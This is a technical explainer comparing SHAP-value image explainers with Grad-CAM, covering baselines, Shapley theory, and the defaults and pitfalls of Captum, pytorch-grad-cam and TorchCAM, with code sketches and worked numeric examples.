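Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input to explain and $z$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on the known features $S$. If no features are known, the formula gives the model's average output, which SHAP calls the base value. The attributions add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the base value.

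Infinitely many sets of attributions have the right sum because, as Wang and colleagues point out in their review of gradient-based methods, there is only one output but an unknown attribution for every feature. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values also meet two other conditions. A missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output in every combination of features as it did before.

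A network needs a complete image as input, so missing pixels must be filled in. The SHAP formula requires natural images that match the visible pixels exactly, but too few are available. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggest assuming that the features are independent, so the missing pixels can take their values from any other image. A cruder approximation sets each missing pixel to its average value.

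The number of combinations is another obstacle, because an exact calculation would run the network on every one. An image cut into 50 patches has $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$.

### The image explainers in the SHAP library

The software library that accompanies the paper, also called SHAP, has several ways to approximate the values for images.

**Kernel SHAP** needs only the network's outputs. The user first groups the pixels into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The software then runs the network on many versions of the image with different superpixels missing, and fits a linear function with one coefficient per superpixel to the outputs. The fit gives each combination the weight

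$$\pi(S) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M - |S|)}$$

With four superpixels, a combination of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a combination of two gets 0.125. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, a fit to all combinations gives the exact Shapley values. The method adapts LIME, an earlier technique that also fits a linear function but uses weights chosen by rule of thumb. LIME replaces a missing superpixel with an average of neighbouring pixels.

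**The partition explainer**, the SHAP library's default for images, splits the picture into two halves, then keeps splitting those into smaller rectangles. At the first split, the two halves are the players in the Shapley calculation. When the explainer divides one half further, it keeps the other either entirely visible or entirely hidden. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that counts only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. Four patches grouped into two pairs have 8 such orders, out of 24 possible.

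According to SHAP's documentation, the number of runs then grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and would still need about 2.5 billion runs, so the user sets a limit. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 runs. Each cut needs at least one new run, so with 500 runs the average patch cannot be much smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Hidden patches can be blurred, set to a fixed value, or inpainted (filled in from their surroundings).

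**The deep explainer** works backwards through the network, using the DeepLIFT technique. For each component, it divides the change in output by the change in input, both measured from a reference input, and multiplies these ratios from layer to layer. In the earlier example of a score that levels off, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero. The deep explainer instead compares $a = 2$ with a reference of 0. The score rises by 1 while $a$ rises by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole score.

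The library repeats this for a set of background images and averages the results. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of background images. According to SHAP's documentation, 100 is good and 1,000 is very good.

**The gradient explainer** computes expected gradients. It draws a background image $r$ and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, takes the gradient at a point on the straight line between $r$ and the image, and averages over many draws. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, from the manual of another explanation package, gives the formula, which for a single feature is

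$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r,\,\alpha}\left[ (x_i - r_i)\, \frac{\partial f\left(r + \alpha (x - r)\right)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

For the score that levels off, with a background of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average of 0.5, multiplied by 2, again gives 1. (Captum's *GradientShap* uses the same kind of average and adds noise to the image.)

Expected gradients are close to SHAP values but not always equal to them. For example, with the function $f = x_1 x_2^2$, a baseline of zero and the input (1, 1), the output is zero unless both features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Expected gradients give 1/3 to the first feature and 2/3 to the second, which also add up to 1.

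| Explainer | Access it needs | Work per image | What replaces missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | outputs only | one run per sampled combination | the user's choice, such as an average of neighbouring pixels |
| Partition | outputs only | 300 to 500 runs recommended | blur, inpainting or a fixed value |
| Deep | the network's layers and gradients | grows with the number of background images | 100 to 1,000 background images |
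| Gradient | gradients | 200 samples by default | background images |

### SHAP values for feature maps

The deep and gradient explainers can also use the values in an inner layer's feature maps as the features, as in Grad-CAM, instead of the pixels. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* does this with the gradient explainer for two photographs, using 200 samples per explanation and 50 ImageNet photographs as the background. Every feature-map value gets its own attribution, and the plot adds up the attributions across channels at each cell.

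The example explains what it calls the seventh layer, but index 7 refers to different layers in PyTorch and Keras. In PyTorch's VGG-16, where ReLUs count as layers, it is the fourth convolution, and its input has 128 maps of 112 by 112 cells. In SHAP's Keras version, *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet*, it is the fifth convolution, and its input maps have 56 by 56 cells. The PyTorch example also explains class scores, while the Keras example explains probabilities. Both layers come early in the network, so neither picture is directly comparable to a Grad-CAM heatmap from the last convolutional layer.

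The SHAP library does not include Grad-CAM, although the name "gradient explainer" may suggest it does. SHAP's *API Reference* does not list Grad-CAM among its explainers, and the *Release notes* mention no such addition up to version 0.52.0 (May 2026) or in the 0.53.0 release candidate. A figure that shows both SHAP values and a Grad-CAM heatmap therefore combines output from SHAP and other software, which may use a different layer or target.

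### Where the two methods coincide

Suppose that, as in the proof for HiResCAM, a single linear layer follows the feature maps and multiplies each value $A^k_{ij}$ by its own weight $w^c_{kij}$. Let every feature-map value be a player, and let a missing value take the baseline value $R^k_{ij}$. If the value at cell $(i,j)$ of map $k$ joins any group, only its own term in the class score changes, from $w^c_{kij} R^k_{ij}$ to $w^c_{kij} A^k_{ij}$. It adds the same amount whichever players are already present, so the average over all orders is that amount:

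$$\phi^k_{ij} = w^c_{kij} \left( A^k_{ij} - R^k_{ij} \right)$$

The weight $w^c_{kij}$ is also the gradient of the score. With a baseline of zero, adding up the channels gives

$$\sum_k \phi^k_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij} = H^c_{ij}$$

This is the HiResCAM map before its ReLU. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, this map is also Grad-CAM's signed map $S^c_{ij}$. On such a network, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer computes exact Shapley values from one backward pass, and its ReLU then sets the negative ones to zero.

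Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for linear models in general, with the average input as the baseline. They state that the base value is the bias $b$, but the base value and the attributions sum to the model's output only if the base value is $b + \sum_i w_i \mathbb{E}[x_i]$.

In networks with several fully connected layers, the amount a value adds depends on which others are present, so the equality no longer holds. ShapleyCAM includes second derivatives to approximate the Shapley values more closely.

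### What a different baseline changes

The SHAP library normally uses background images, and their feature maps are not zero. Each cell's value then differs from the Grad-CAM value by

$$\sum_k \phi^k_{ij} - S^c_{ij} = - \sum_k w^c_{kij} R^k_{ij}$$

The earlier photograph, with a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right, shows the effect. The first feature map is 4 at the cat, the second is 8 at the dog, and their weights per cell for "cat" are 0.75 and −0.25. Suppose the background consists of pictures full of dogs, in which the first map is 0 everywhere and the second is 4 at every cell.

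| | Zero baseline (Grad-CAM before the ReLU) | Background of dog pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (cat) | 3 | 4 |
| Top right (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right (dog) | −2 | −1 |
| Cat score of the baseline | 0 | −4 |
| Sum of the four cells | 1 | 5 |

The empty corners now count as evidence for "cat", because the background pictures have a dog there and this photograph doesn't. Both columns are exact, but they compare the cat score of 1 with different baselines, 0 in the first column and −4 in the second.

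### Comparing the two pictures

| | Grad-CAM heatmap | SHAP values for an image |
|---|---|---|
| Units | none after normalization | those of the output, such as probability |
| Sign | positive only | positive and negative |
| Sum | the class score minus the bias, but only before the ReLU and on pooled networks | the output minus the baseline output |
| Resolution | the grid of the chosen layer | pixels, patches or cells, depending on the explainer |
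| Cost | one forward and one backward pass | usually hundreds of passes |
| Baseline | feature maps of zero, never stated | the user's choice |

The units matter most when comparing images. In any image, a SHAP value of 0.3 for a patch means that the patch accounts for 30 percentage points of probability relative to the baseline. Normalizing a Grad-CAM heatmap removes this information.

In an example from SHAP's documentation, the partition explainer took about 6 seconds per image with 500 runs of the classifier on masked images. Cai measured about 36 milliseconds for Grad-CAM, though on a different computer. The gap narrows when users explain many classes at once, because each run returns the outputs for all classes. In the ResNet-50 example, SHAP explains the four most probable classes from the same runs, whereas Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each.

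SHAP's finer resolution is only partly an advantage. Pixel attributions avoid the problem that a feature-map cell depends on a much wider area of the image than the heatmap suggests. But pixels are further from the output than feature maps are, and according to the library's VGG-16 example, this makes explanations in terms of the input image harder.

A SHAP picture and a Grad-CAM heatmap can disagree even if both are correct. For example, in the classifier that recognizes boats by water, each patch of water adds 0.25 to the probability of "boat". SHAP gives each patch 0.25 if the background consists of blank images, but zero if it consists of other photographs of the sea with water in the same places, because the water then doesn't distinguish this photograph from the others. A Grad-CAM heatmap would mark the water either way. A reader who saw only the second SHAP picture might wrongly conclude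 that the classifier ignores water.

Overlapping evidence can have a similar effect. Suppose two filters detect a cat's left and right ear, and the cat score is the sum of their responses, up to a maximum of 1. If both responses are 1, a small change to either has no effect on the score, so the gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. With a zero baseline, SHAP still gives each ear a value of 1/2, because setting both responses to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0, and the ears contribute equally to that difference.

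Some disagreements between SHAP and Grad-CAM reveal an error. In the four-cell network used to test averaging, the Shapley values for a zero baseline are the cells' true contributions, and Grad-CAM's values differ from them. Both methods use the same layer, target and baseline, and the later layers are linear, so the difference can only come from Grad-CAM's averaging. On a real network, a user would have to match the layer, target and baseline before learning anything from a comparison.

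### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one set of attributions meets their conditions assumes a fixed $v$. For images, blurring, inpainting and background photographs each define $v$ differently, so each has its own unique Shapley values. Wang and colleagues also caution that such conditions may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful or useful.

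Defenders of SHAP can answer that any statement about what raised a score involves comparison with a baseline, and that SHAP lets the user choose that baseline. Grad-CAM's baseline of zero is also a choice, but nobody makes it deliberately. This is a good reason to report the baseline with every SHAP picture. Users still have to decide which baseline to use, though, and one that looks neutral may not be. In the ResNet-50 example, the base values are the network's probabilities for a fully masked image. One of the 1,000 classes has a base value of 0.20, while the average is 0.001.

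Correlated features are another problem for SHAP. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every natural photograph, and the network simply outputs the value of the first. Both pixels are 1 in the photograph being explained and 0 on average. SHAP's original definition gives each pixel 1/2, because knowing either one reveals the other, so a pixel that the network ignores receives half the credit. If the software instead assumes that the pixels are independent, they get 1 and 0. These values describe the network correctly, but computing them requires images in which the two pixels differ. The network was not trained on such images, so its output for them may be erratic, as in deletion tests.

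The partition explainer partly solves this problem. If both pixels are in the same patch, the patch gets a total of 1 under either definition. SHAP's documentation describes this as one of the method's main advantages, provided that the groups contain features that belong together. For images, however, the library divides the picture with straight horizontal and vertical cuts, according to the documentation of its image masker. A cut can run through an ear, and the method then has to divide the ear's credit between two patches.

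Shapley values are meant to share out a total among features, so they also do not predict what would happen if a feature were removed. The fever in the sickness example has a value of 1, but removing it would raise the patient's score from 2 to 5. If the score for both symptoms were 0 instead of 2, each symptom would have a Shapley value of 0, although removing either one would raise the score to 5. A feature with a value of zero can therefore still have a strong effect. No method that gives one number per feature can fully describe how features interact.

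Sampling adds some uncertainty to SHAP values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) notes that most methods that use only a model's outputs rely on sampling, which makes them either slow or highly variable. Two runs on the same image can therefore give different SHAP values, whereas Grad-CAM uses no random samples. The deep explainer avoids sampling combinations of features but still depends on which background images are chosen. SHAP's gradient explainer has options to fix the random draws and return the variance of the estimates, so users can check whether a patch's value is larger than the noise.

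The original evidence that people find SHAP values natural is also narrow. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between the two symptoms. They asked another 52 to divide 5 dollars among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions correctly and were paid only for the best result. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. In both tasks, people's answers agreed better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But the tasks had only two or three features and a rule that the participants knew, so the results are weak evidence that people find SHAP values natural for a picture with hundreds of coloured patches and an unknown rule.

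Lundberg and Lee's only test on images used a small CNN for handwritten digits. They removed the 20% of pixels that each method ranked as most useful for turning an 8 into a 3, and measured how far the network's output shifted towards 3. The methods closest to true Shapley values produced the largest shifts. The test covered 20 images and compared SHAP with LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT, but not with Grad-CAM. Kernel SHAP ran the network 50,000 times per image.

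## Grad-CAM in Captum and other libraries

Several software libraries offer Grad-CAM, but they can draw different heatmaps for the same network, image and class, because their default settings differ.

### What an implementation has to do

A framework such as PyTorch normally returns only a network's final output. To get the feature maps, a Grad-CAM program attaches a hook to the chosen layer. A hook is a function, and the framework runs this one whenever the layer produces its output. Another hook collects the gradients when backpropagation reaches the layer.

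MONAI, a library for medical imaging, follows the usual sequence. It switches the network to evaluation mode, which turns off random training steps such as dropout. It then runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps. If the user hasn't named a class, it takes the one with the highest score. It backpropagates from the chosen class's score and reads the stored gradients. If there are none, it warns that the layer may have gradients switched off, as frozen layers do.

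The program then averages the gradients, computes the weighted sum and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Libraries differ mostly in these last steps and in the choice of layer.

### Captum's LayerGradCam

Captum is an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models. Its Grad-CAM function is called `LayerGradCam`. This sketch applies it to a ResNet-50, with `image` standing for any photograph:

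```python
from captum.attr import LayerGradCam, LayerAttribution
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights

weights = ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT
model = resnet50(weights=weights).eval()
x = weights.transforms()(image).unsqueeze(0)   # 1 x 3 x 224 x 224
c = model(x).argmax().item()                   # highest class score

gradcam = LayerGradCam(model, model.layer4)
signed = gradcam.attribute(x, target=c)        # 1 x 1 x 7 x 7
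heatmap = LayerAttribution.interpolate(
    signed.relu(), x.shape[2:], interpolate_mode="bilinear")
```

Captum's code follows the Grad-CAM formula closely. It averages the gradients over all spatial dimensions, so it also works on three-dimensional scans. It then multiplies each feature map by its average gradient and sums the products across channels. With `attr_dim_summation=False`, it skips the sum and returns one map per channel, so users can see which filters contributed to a highlighted region.

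By default, `LayerGradCam` does not apply the final ReLU. To match the paper, the user must set `relu_attributions=True` or remove the negative values afterwards, as the sketch does. Captum's documentation is inconsistent, since its *Algorithm Descriptions* states that the method applies a ReLU and returns only non-negative values.

Keeping the sign preserves information but causes trouble in programs written for maps without negative values. In the earlier photograph of a cat and a dog, the signed map for "cat" had 3 and 0 in the top row and 0 and −2 in the bottom row. The table shows three ways to bring this map into the range from 0 to 1, with a slash separating the map's two rows.

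| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| ReLU, then divide by the maximum | 1, 0 / 0, 0 |
| Subtract the minimum, then divide by the new maximum | 1, 0.4 / 0.4, 0 |
| Absolute values, then divide by the maximum | 1, 0 / 0, 0.67 |

The second treatment gives the empty corners 40% of full brightness, although they contributed nothing. The third makes the dog look like evidence for "cat".

`LayerGradCam` returns a small grid, which can be enlarged in a separate step with Captum's `interpolate` function. Its default mode, "nearest", turns each cell of a 7 by 7 grid into a uniform square of 32 by 32 pixels when the grid is enlarged to 224 by 224. The paper uses bilinear interpolation, but Captum defaults to "nearest" because it also works for signals and three-dimensional scans, according to Captum's *Guided GradCAM*. The squares look crude, but they show the map's true resolution, which bilinear interpolation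 hides.

The ReLU has to come before bilinear interpolation. At the centre of the cat and dog photograph, where the four cells meet, interpolating the signed map gives (3 + 0 + 0 − 2)/4 = 0.25. Applying the ReLU first changes the −2 to 0, so the result is 0.75. With "nearest" interpolation, the order makes no difference.

### Choosing the layer and the target in Captum

The example in Captum's source code takes the feature maps from `conv4`, the last convolution of a small network. Most PyTorch models apply the ReLU as a separate step after the convolution, so these feature maps contain values from before the ReLU. With such values, Grad-CAM can highlight cells that did not support the class. The sketch above avoids this because `layer4` of a ResNet ends with a ReLU. Users can also name the pooling layer and set `attribute_to_layer_input=True`, which makes Captum use the pooling layer's input.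 On a ResNet, Grad-CAM splits the class score exactly for that input.

PyTorch's official tutorial, *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021), applies `LayerGradCam` to a less suitable layer, a convolution in the third of a ResNet-18's four groups of layers. Its grid has 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The values come from before the skip connection is added and before the block's final ReLU, so they leave out everything the skip connection carries past that convolution. The tutorial says only that such maps can give insight into hidden layers, which is fair, but someone who copies the line of code to explain a prediction gets a different heatmap from the one the Grad-CAM paper describes.

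`LayerGradCam` also has no option for rearranging a transformer's tokens. If a layer of ViT-B/16 outputs 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, the code treats the tokens as channels. It averages the gradients over the 768 numbers, adds up the tokens and returns 768 values, none of which corresponds to a location in the image. It raises no error, so the user has to notice the odd shape of the result.

The target is whatever output the user's model returns. Captum's example describes a network that returns class probabilities, but the paper uses class scores, and the two can produce different heatmaps. The standard ResNets in torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, return class scores, so the sketch matches the paper. If a model ends in a softmax, the user must remove the softmax to match the paper.

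Captum accepts any function that runs the model, which makes contrastive heatmaps easy. To find out why the network preferred one class to another, the function can return the difference between their scores:

```python
def contrast(x):
    y = model(x)
    return y[:, cat] - y[:, dog]

signed = LayerGradCam(contrast, model.layer4).attribute(x)
```

Here `cat` and `dog` are the index numbers of the two classes. The function returns one number per image, so Captum needs no target.

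### Primary, layer and neuron attribution

Captum sorts its methods into three groups by what they explain and what they attribute it to. The table gives the size of each group's result for a ResNet-50, whose last 2,048 feature maps are each 7 by 7 cells.

| Group | What it measures | Size of the result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | contribution of each input value to the output | 3 × 224 × 224 | `GuidedGradCam`, `GradientShap`, `Occlusion` |
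| Layer | contribution of each value in a layer to the output | 2,048 × 7 × 7, or 1 × 7 × 7 for `LayerGradCam` | `LayerGradCam`, `LayerGradientXActivation`, `LayerGradientShap` |
| Neuron | contribution of each input value to one value inside the network | 3 × 224 × 224 | `NeuronGradient`, `NeuronGuidedBackprop` |

Grad-CAM belongs in the layer group because it computes gradients only back to the chosen layer, not to the pixels. Each number in the result corresponds to one cell of that layer's grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image adds no information about individual pixels.

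`GuidedGradCam` is a primary method because guided backpropagation continues down to the pixels. Captum multiplies the guided backpropagation result by the enlarged Grad-CAM map and returns a value for every pixel and colour channel. Unlike `LayerGradCam`, `GuidedGradCam` first removes the negative values from the Grad-CAM map. It also enlarges the map with nearest-neighbour interpolation unless the user changes the setting, so the product can show sharp edges at the borders between the map's cells, even where the image has no edges. Captum warns that it can change the gradients only of ReLUs defined as separate modules. If the model calls ReLU as a plain function, the ordinary gradient passes through, and the result is no longer true guided backpropagation.

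`GradientShap` multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so it also gives a value for each colour channel of each pixel. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists it as needing several baselines per image, while `LayerGradCam` needs none. With the layer version, `LayerGradientShap`, users can compare SHAP values and Grad-CAM on the same grid.

Captum can compute a HiResCAM map, although its documentation lists no method by that name. `LayerGradientXActivation`, described in Captum's *Layer Attribution*, multiplies each activation in a layer by its gradient. Summing the products over the channels gives the HiResCAM map before its ReLU.

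### pytorch-grad-cam

Jacob Gildenblat and other contributors develop pytorch-grad-cam, a library devoted to heatmaps of this kind. Its PyPI page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists 19 methods, including Grad-CAM, most of its well-known variants, and two general procedures, RefineCAM and SESS, that work with any of the others. RefineCAM combines maps from several layers. SESS enlarges the image to several sizes, computes a map for each of many overlapping windows, and merges the results.

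The basic call is short. With the model, image and class from the Captum sketch, it is:

```python
from pytorch_grad_cam import GradCAM
from pytorch_grad_cam.utils.model_targets import ClassifierOutputTarget

with GradCAM(model=model, target_layers=[model.layer4[-1]]) as cam:
    scaled = cam(input_tensor=x, targets=[ClassifierOutputTarget(c)])[0]
```

The result is already the size of the image and has values from 0 to 1. This makes it easy to draw but discards the original values.

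Some of the package's 19 methods can produce the same map, so agreement between them doesn't always make a highlight more trustworthy. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM are the same calculation at the last layer, so three matching maps are no stronger evidence than one. Similarly, `GradCAMElementWise` equals LayerCAM whenever the feature maps contain no negative values. The package's remarks on the methods are also based on different standards. Its description of HiResCAM as provably faithful for certain models is correct. Its comment that Eigen-CAM "seems to give great results" can only refer to how the maps look, because Eigen-CAM ignores the class.

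In pytorch-grad-cam, a target is a function that takes the network's output and returns a single number. `ClassifierOutputTarget(281)` returns the output for class 281, which is "tabby cat" in ImageNet. Targets also work for tasks other than classification. For semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, a target can add up the "cat" scores over a chosen region. For object detection, it can return the score of one box. If the user gives no target, the library computes the heatmap for the highest-scoring class, according to its *Introduction*. This default can mislead a user who compares two images or two models, because the heatmaps may be for different classes.

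The library also suggests a layer for each common architecture. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 it recommends the last block, whose output goes straight into the pooling. Two other suggestions need more care:

- For VGG, the suggested layer is the last entry in the list of convolutional layers, which in torchvision's VGG-16 is a max pooling layer. Its grid has 7 by 7 cells, half as fine in each direction as the 14 by 14 grid that Selvaraju and colleagues used.
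- For DenseNet, the last entry is a normalization layer, and the final ReLU comes after it. The user may therefore get feature maps with negative values.

If the user names several layers, the library averages their heatmaps. An older copy of the code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and software, rescales each layer's map to a maximum of 1 before averaging, so a layer with weak evidence counts as much as one with strong evidence.

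For transformers, the `reshape_transform` option turns the tokens back into a grid. The package also includes scores such as ROAD and ARCC. Its combined ROAD score is half the difference between the two removals, so its values are half those from the formula Domeniconi and colleagues use.

### Smoothing

pytorch-grad-cam offers two options to make heatmaps look cleaner. The first, `aug_smooth=True`, computes six heatmaps and averages them. It uses the image and its mirror image, each multiplied by 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The multiplication applies to the image after the usual preprocessing, in which zero stands for the average colour, so it changes the contrast rather than the brightness. The average describes the network's behaviour on six similar inputs instead of one, and takes six times as long.

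The second, `eigen_smooth=True`, replaces the sum over channels with the first principal component of the weighted feature maps. According to PyPI, this removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove evidence. Suppose one filter adds 3 at the top left of a 2 by 2 grid, and another adds 2 at the bottom right. The ordinary map shows both places. The first principal component follows the stronger filter, so the highlight at the bottom right disappears, although it accounts for 40% of the evidence.

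The package's stated aim for the two options is to make the maps fit the objects better. That improves localization, not faithfulness. On a pooled network, maps made with the second option also no longer split the class score exactly.

Captum's equivalent, `NoiseTunnel`, adds random noise to the image several times and combines the attributions. It can return their mean, the mean of their squares or their variance. Brightness in a variance map shows how unstable the attribution is at each place, not how much the place contributed.

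### Other libraries and current versions

*TorchCAM* (Fernandez, 2020) provides nine methods for PyTorch, including CAM, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM. The user creates an extractor, runs the model and then requests the map for a class. If the user doesn't name a layer, the library defaults to the last convolutional layer that still has a spatial grid. The user should check which layer this is.

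The Ecosyste.ms page *torchcam*, which copies the project's description, gives timings for a ResNet-18 on a laptop. The timings exclude the forward pass that every method needs.

| Method | Graphics processor | Main processor |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.11 ms | 0.14 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 3.71 ms | 40.66 ms |
| LayerCAM | 3.65 ms | 40.91 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.21 ms | 41.61 ms |
| Score-CAM | 304.74 ms | 6,796.89 ms |

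On this network, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same signed map up to a constant factor, so CAM avoids the backward pass without losing quality.

These three libraries are for PyTorch. ELI5 offers Grad-CAM for Keras image classifiers, and MindSpore XAI offers it for Huawei's MindSpore framework. MMPretrain, a collection of image classifiers, includes a script that draws heatmaps with pytorch-grad-cam. Quantus mainly scores explanations, including with the randomization tests, and can take heatmaps from other libraries.

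Captum and pytorch-grad-cam both received updates in 2026. Captum 0.9.0 came out in April 2026, about a year after the previous release, according to piwheels' *captum*. It requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* also notes that the developers retired Captum Insights, an interactive viewer, after version 0.8.0. The last part of PyTorch's tutorial still uses the viewer, so that part does not run with the current version. The version users get also depends on where they install Captum from. In June 2026, Anaconda still listed version 0.7.0, which dates from December 2023.

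The current version of pytorch-grad-cam is 1.5.7, and its description cites a paper from May 2026. TorchCAM has changed less recently, with the last code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms in August 2025. Its version 0.4.0 added evaluation metrics and requires PyTorch 2.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of torchcam*.

### How scaling hides a weak heatmap

The code that turns a map into a picture can mislead more than any of these settings. In a copy of pytorch-grad-cam's code on Hugging Face, the program takes each map separately, subtracts its smallest value and divides by its largest remaining value plus 0.0000001. With $L$ for the map after the ReLU, the displayed value is

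$$\hat{L}_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{10^{-7} + \max\left(L - \min L\right)}$$

The table applies this formula to three maps of 2 by 2 cells.

| Map | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence | 12, 3 / 0, 0 | 1, 0.25 / 0, 0 |
| Evidence 1,000 times weaker | 0.012, 0.003 / 0, 0 | 1, 0.25 / 0, 0 |
| Evidence spread almost evenly | 10, 9 / 9, 9 | 1, 0 / 0, 0 |

The first two maps produce the same picture. On a ResNet, where the values are contributions to the class score, the first could come from a confident prediction and the second from a class for which the network detected almost no evidence. The small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero and noticeably dims the picture only when the largest value is close to 0.0000001.

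The third map has a separate problem: its brightest cell contains only 10 of the 37 units of evidence, or 27%, but it looks like the only cell that mattered. Subtracting the minimum removes the evidence that all cells share. The subtraction changes nothing if at least one cell is zero, as is common after the ReLU, but otherwise it can turn a broad map into a small spot.

To compare heatmaps, a user can divide their unscaled values, which `LayerGradCam` returns, by the same number. With 12 as the divisor, the weak map reaches only 0.001 and correctly looks blank. For a single heatmap, printing the largest unscaled value beside the picture shows readers its scale, and this value is more useful alongside the class score and probability.

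Scaling can reverse a map. By default, an older version of MONAI scales the largest value to 0 and the smallest to 1, so the darkest areas are the ones that contributed most. A reader who assumes the usual order would think they contributed least.

### One prediction in three libraries

The libraries are most useful together when each comparison changes only one thing. The workflow below is for explaining a single ResNet-50 prediction and uses the variables from the code above.

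1. **Fix the prediction.** Choose the class $c$ once and use its number in every library. Record the class score and the probability.
2. **Compute the signed map with Captum.** On this network the map's cells must add up to the class score minus the bias. In code, `signed.sum()` should equal `model(x)[0, c] - model.fc.bias[c]` up to rounding. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a wrong layer, a wrong target or a ReLU that removed negative values.
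3. **Compute Grad-CAM and HiResCAM with pytorch-grad-cam.** Both should match Captum's map after the ReLU, enlargement and scaling. Agreement shows that the code is right, and says nothing new about the network.
4. **Change the baseline.** Make a blurred copy of the image and use it as the only baseline for Captum's `LayerGradientShap`, without added noise. Add up the result over the channels. This gives SHAP values for the cells, measured against the blurred image.
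5. **Move to the pixels.** Run SHAP's partition explainer on the class score, with the same blurred copy for the hidden patches. Add up its values within each of the 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels that correspond to the cells.

Grad-CAM's implicit baseline is a set of feature maps that are all zero. For a blurred image $r$, step 4 should therefore give exactly the difference between two signed maps:

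$$\sum_k \phi^k_{ij} = S^c_{ij}(x) - S^c_{ij}(r)$$

The layers after the feature maps are linear here, so the random sampling in `LayerGradientShap` has no effect. Any difference between its map and the Grad-CAM map therefore comes from the baseline. If a highlight disappears in step 4, the blurred image contains the same evidence, such as a large area of blue water that blurring leaves unchanged.

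The maps from steps 4 and 5 have the same total, the class score of the image minus that of the blurred copy, so they can differ only in how they distribute it across the image. If a cell has a high value in step 4 but the pixels beneath it have low values in step 5, the cell probably responded to pixels elsewhere in its large receptive field. The maps can also differ because some pixels matter only in combination, or because the partition explainer uses a limited number of runs.

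If the two still disagree about an important region, the user can blur that region and rerun the network to measure the effect directly.

Several of these checks no longer hold exactly on a network such as VGG-16. Even with correct code, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ where Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients has changed the map.

### What to record

The table lists the settings that determine a heatmap, with the defaults of the two main PyTorch libraries.

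| Setting | Captum, `LayerGradCam` | pytorch-grad-cam |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | the user names one | the user names one or more, and the library averages them |
| Target | the user gives the class number | the highest-scoring class if the user gives none |
| ReLU on the result | no | yes |
| Enlargement | a separate step, "nearest" by default | automatic |
| Normalization | none | each map separately, from 0 to 1 |
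| Smoothing | none, or `NoiseTunnel` | none, or `aug_smooth` and `eigen_smooth` |
| Baseline | none to set | none to set for Grad-CAM |

A record of a Grad-CAM heatmap should include the layer's name, the size of its grid and whether the values come from before or after the ReLU, because the name alone may not be enough. It should also include the target class and whether the output is a class score, a probability or a difference between scores, along with the versions of the library and the network's weights and how the image was preprocessed.

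SHAP values need the baseline as well, along with the number of samples and the random seed. In an example on Captum's PyPI page, integrated gradients and `DeepLiftShap` both give the first input of a small three-input network an attribution of −0.59, while `GradientShap`, with only four noisy samples, gives it −0.15. The baselines are almost identical, so most of the gap comes from the sampling and the added noise. A fixed seed would reproduce the −0.15 exactly, but only more samples would show whether it is close to the value the method is meant to estimate.
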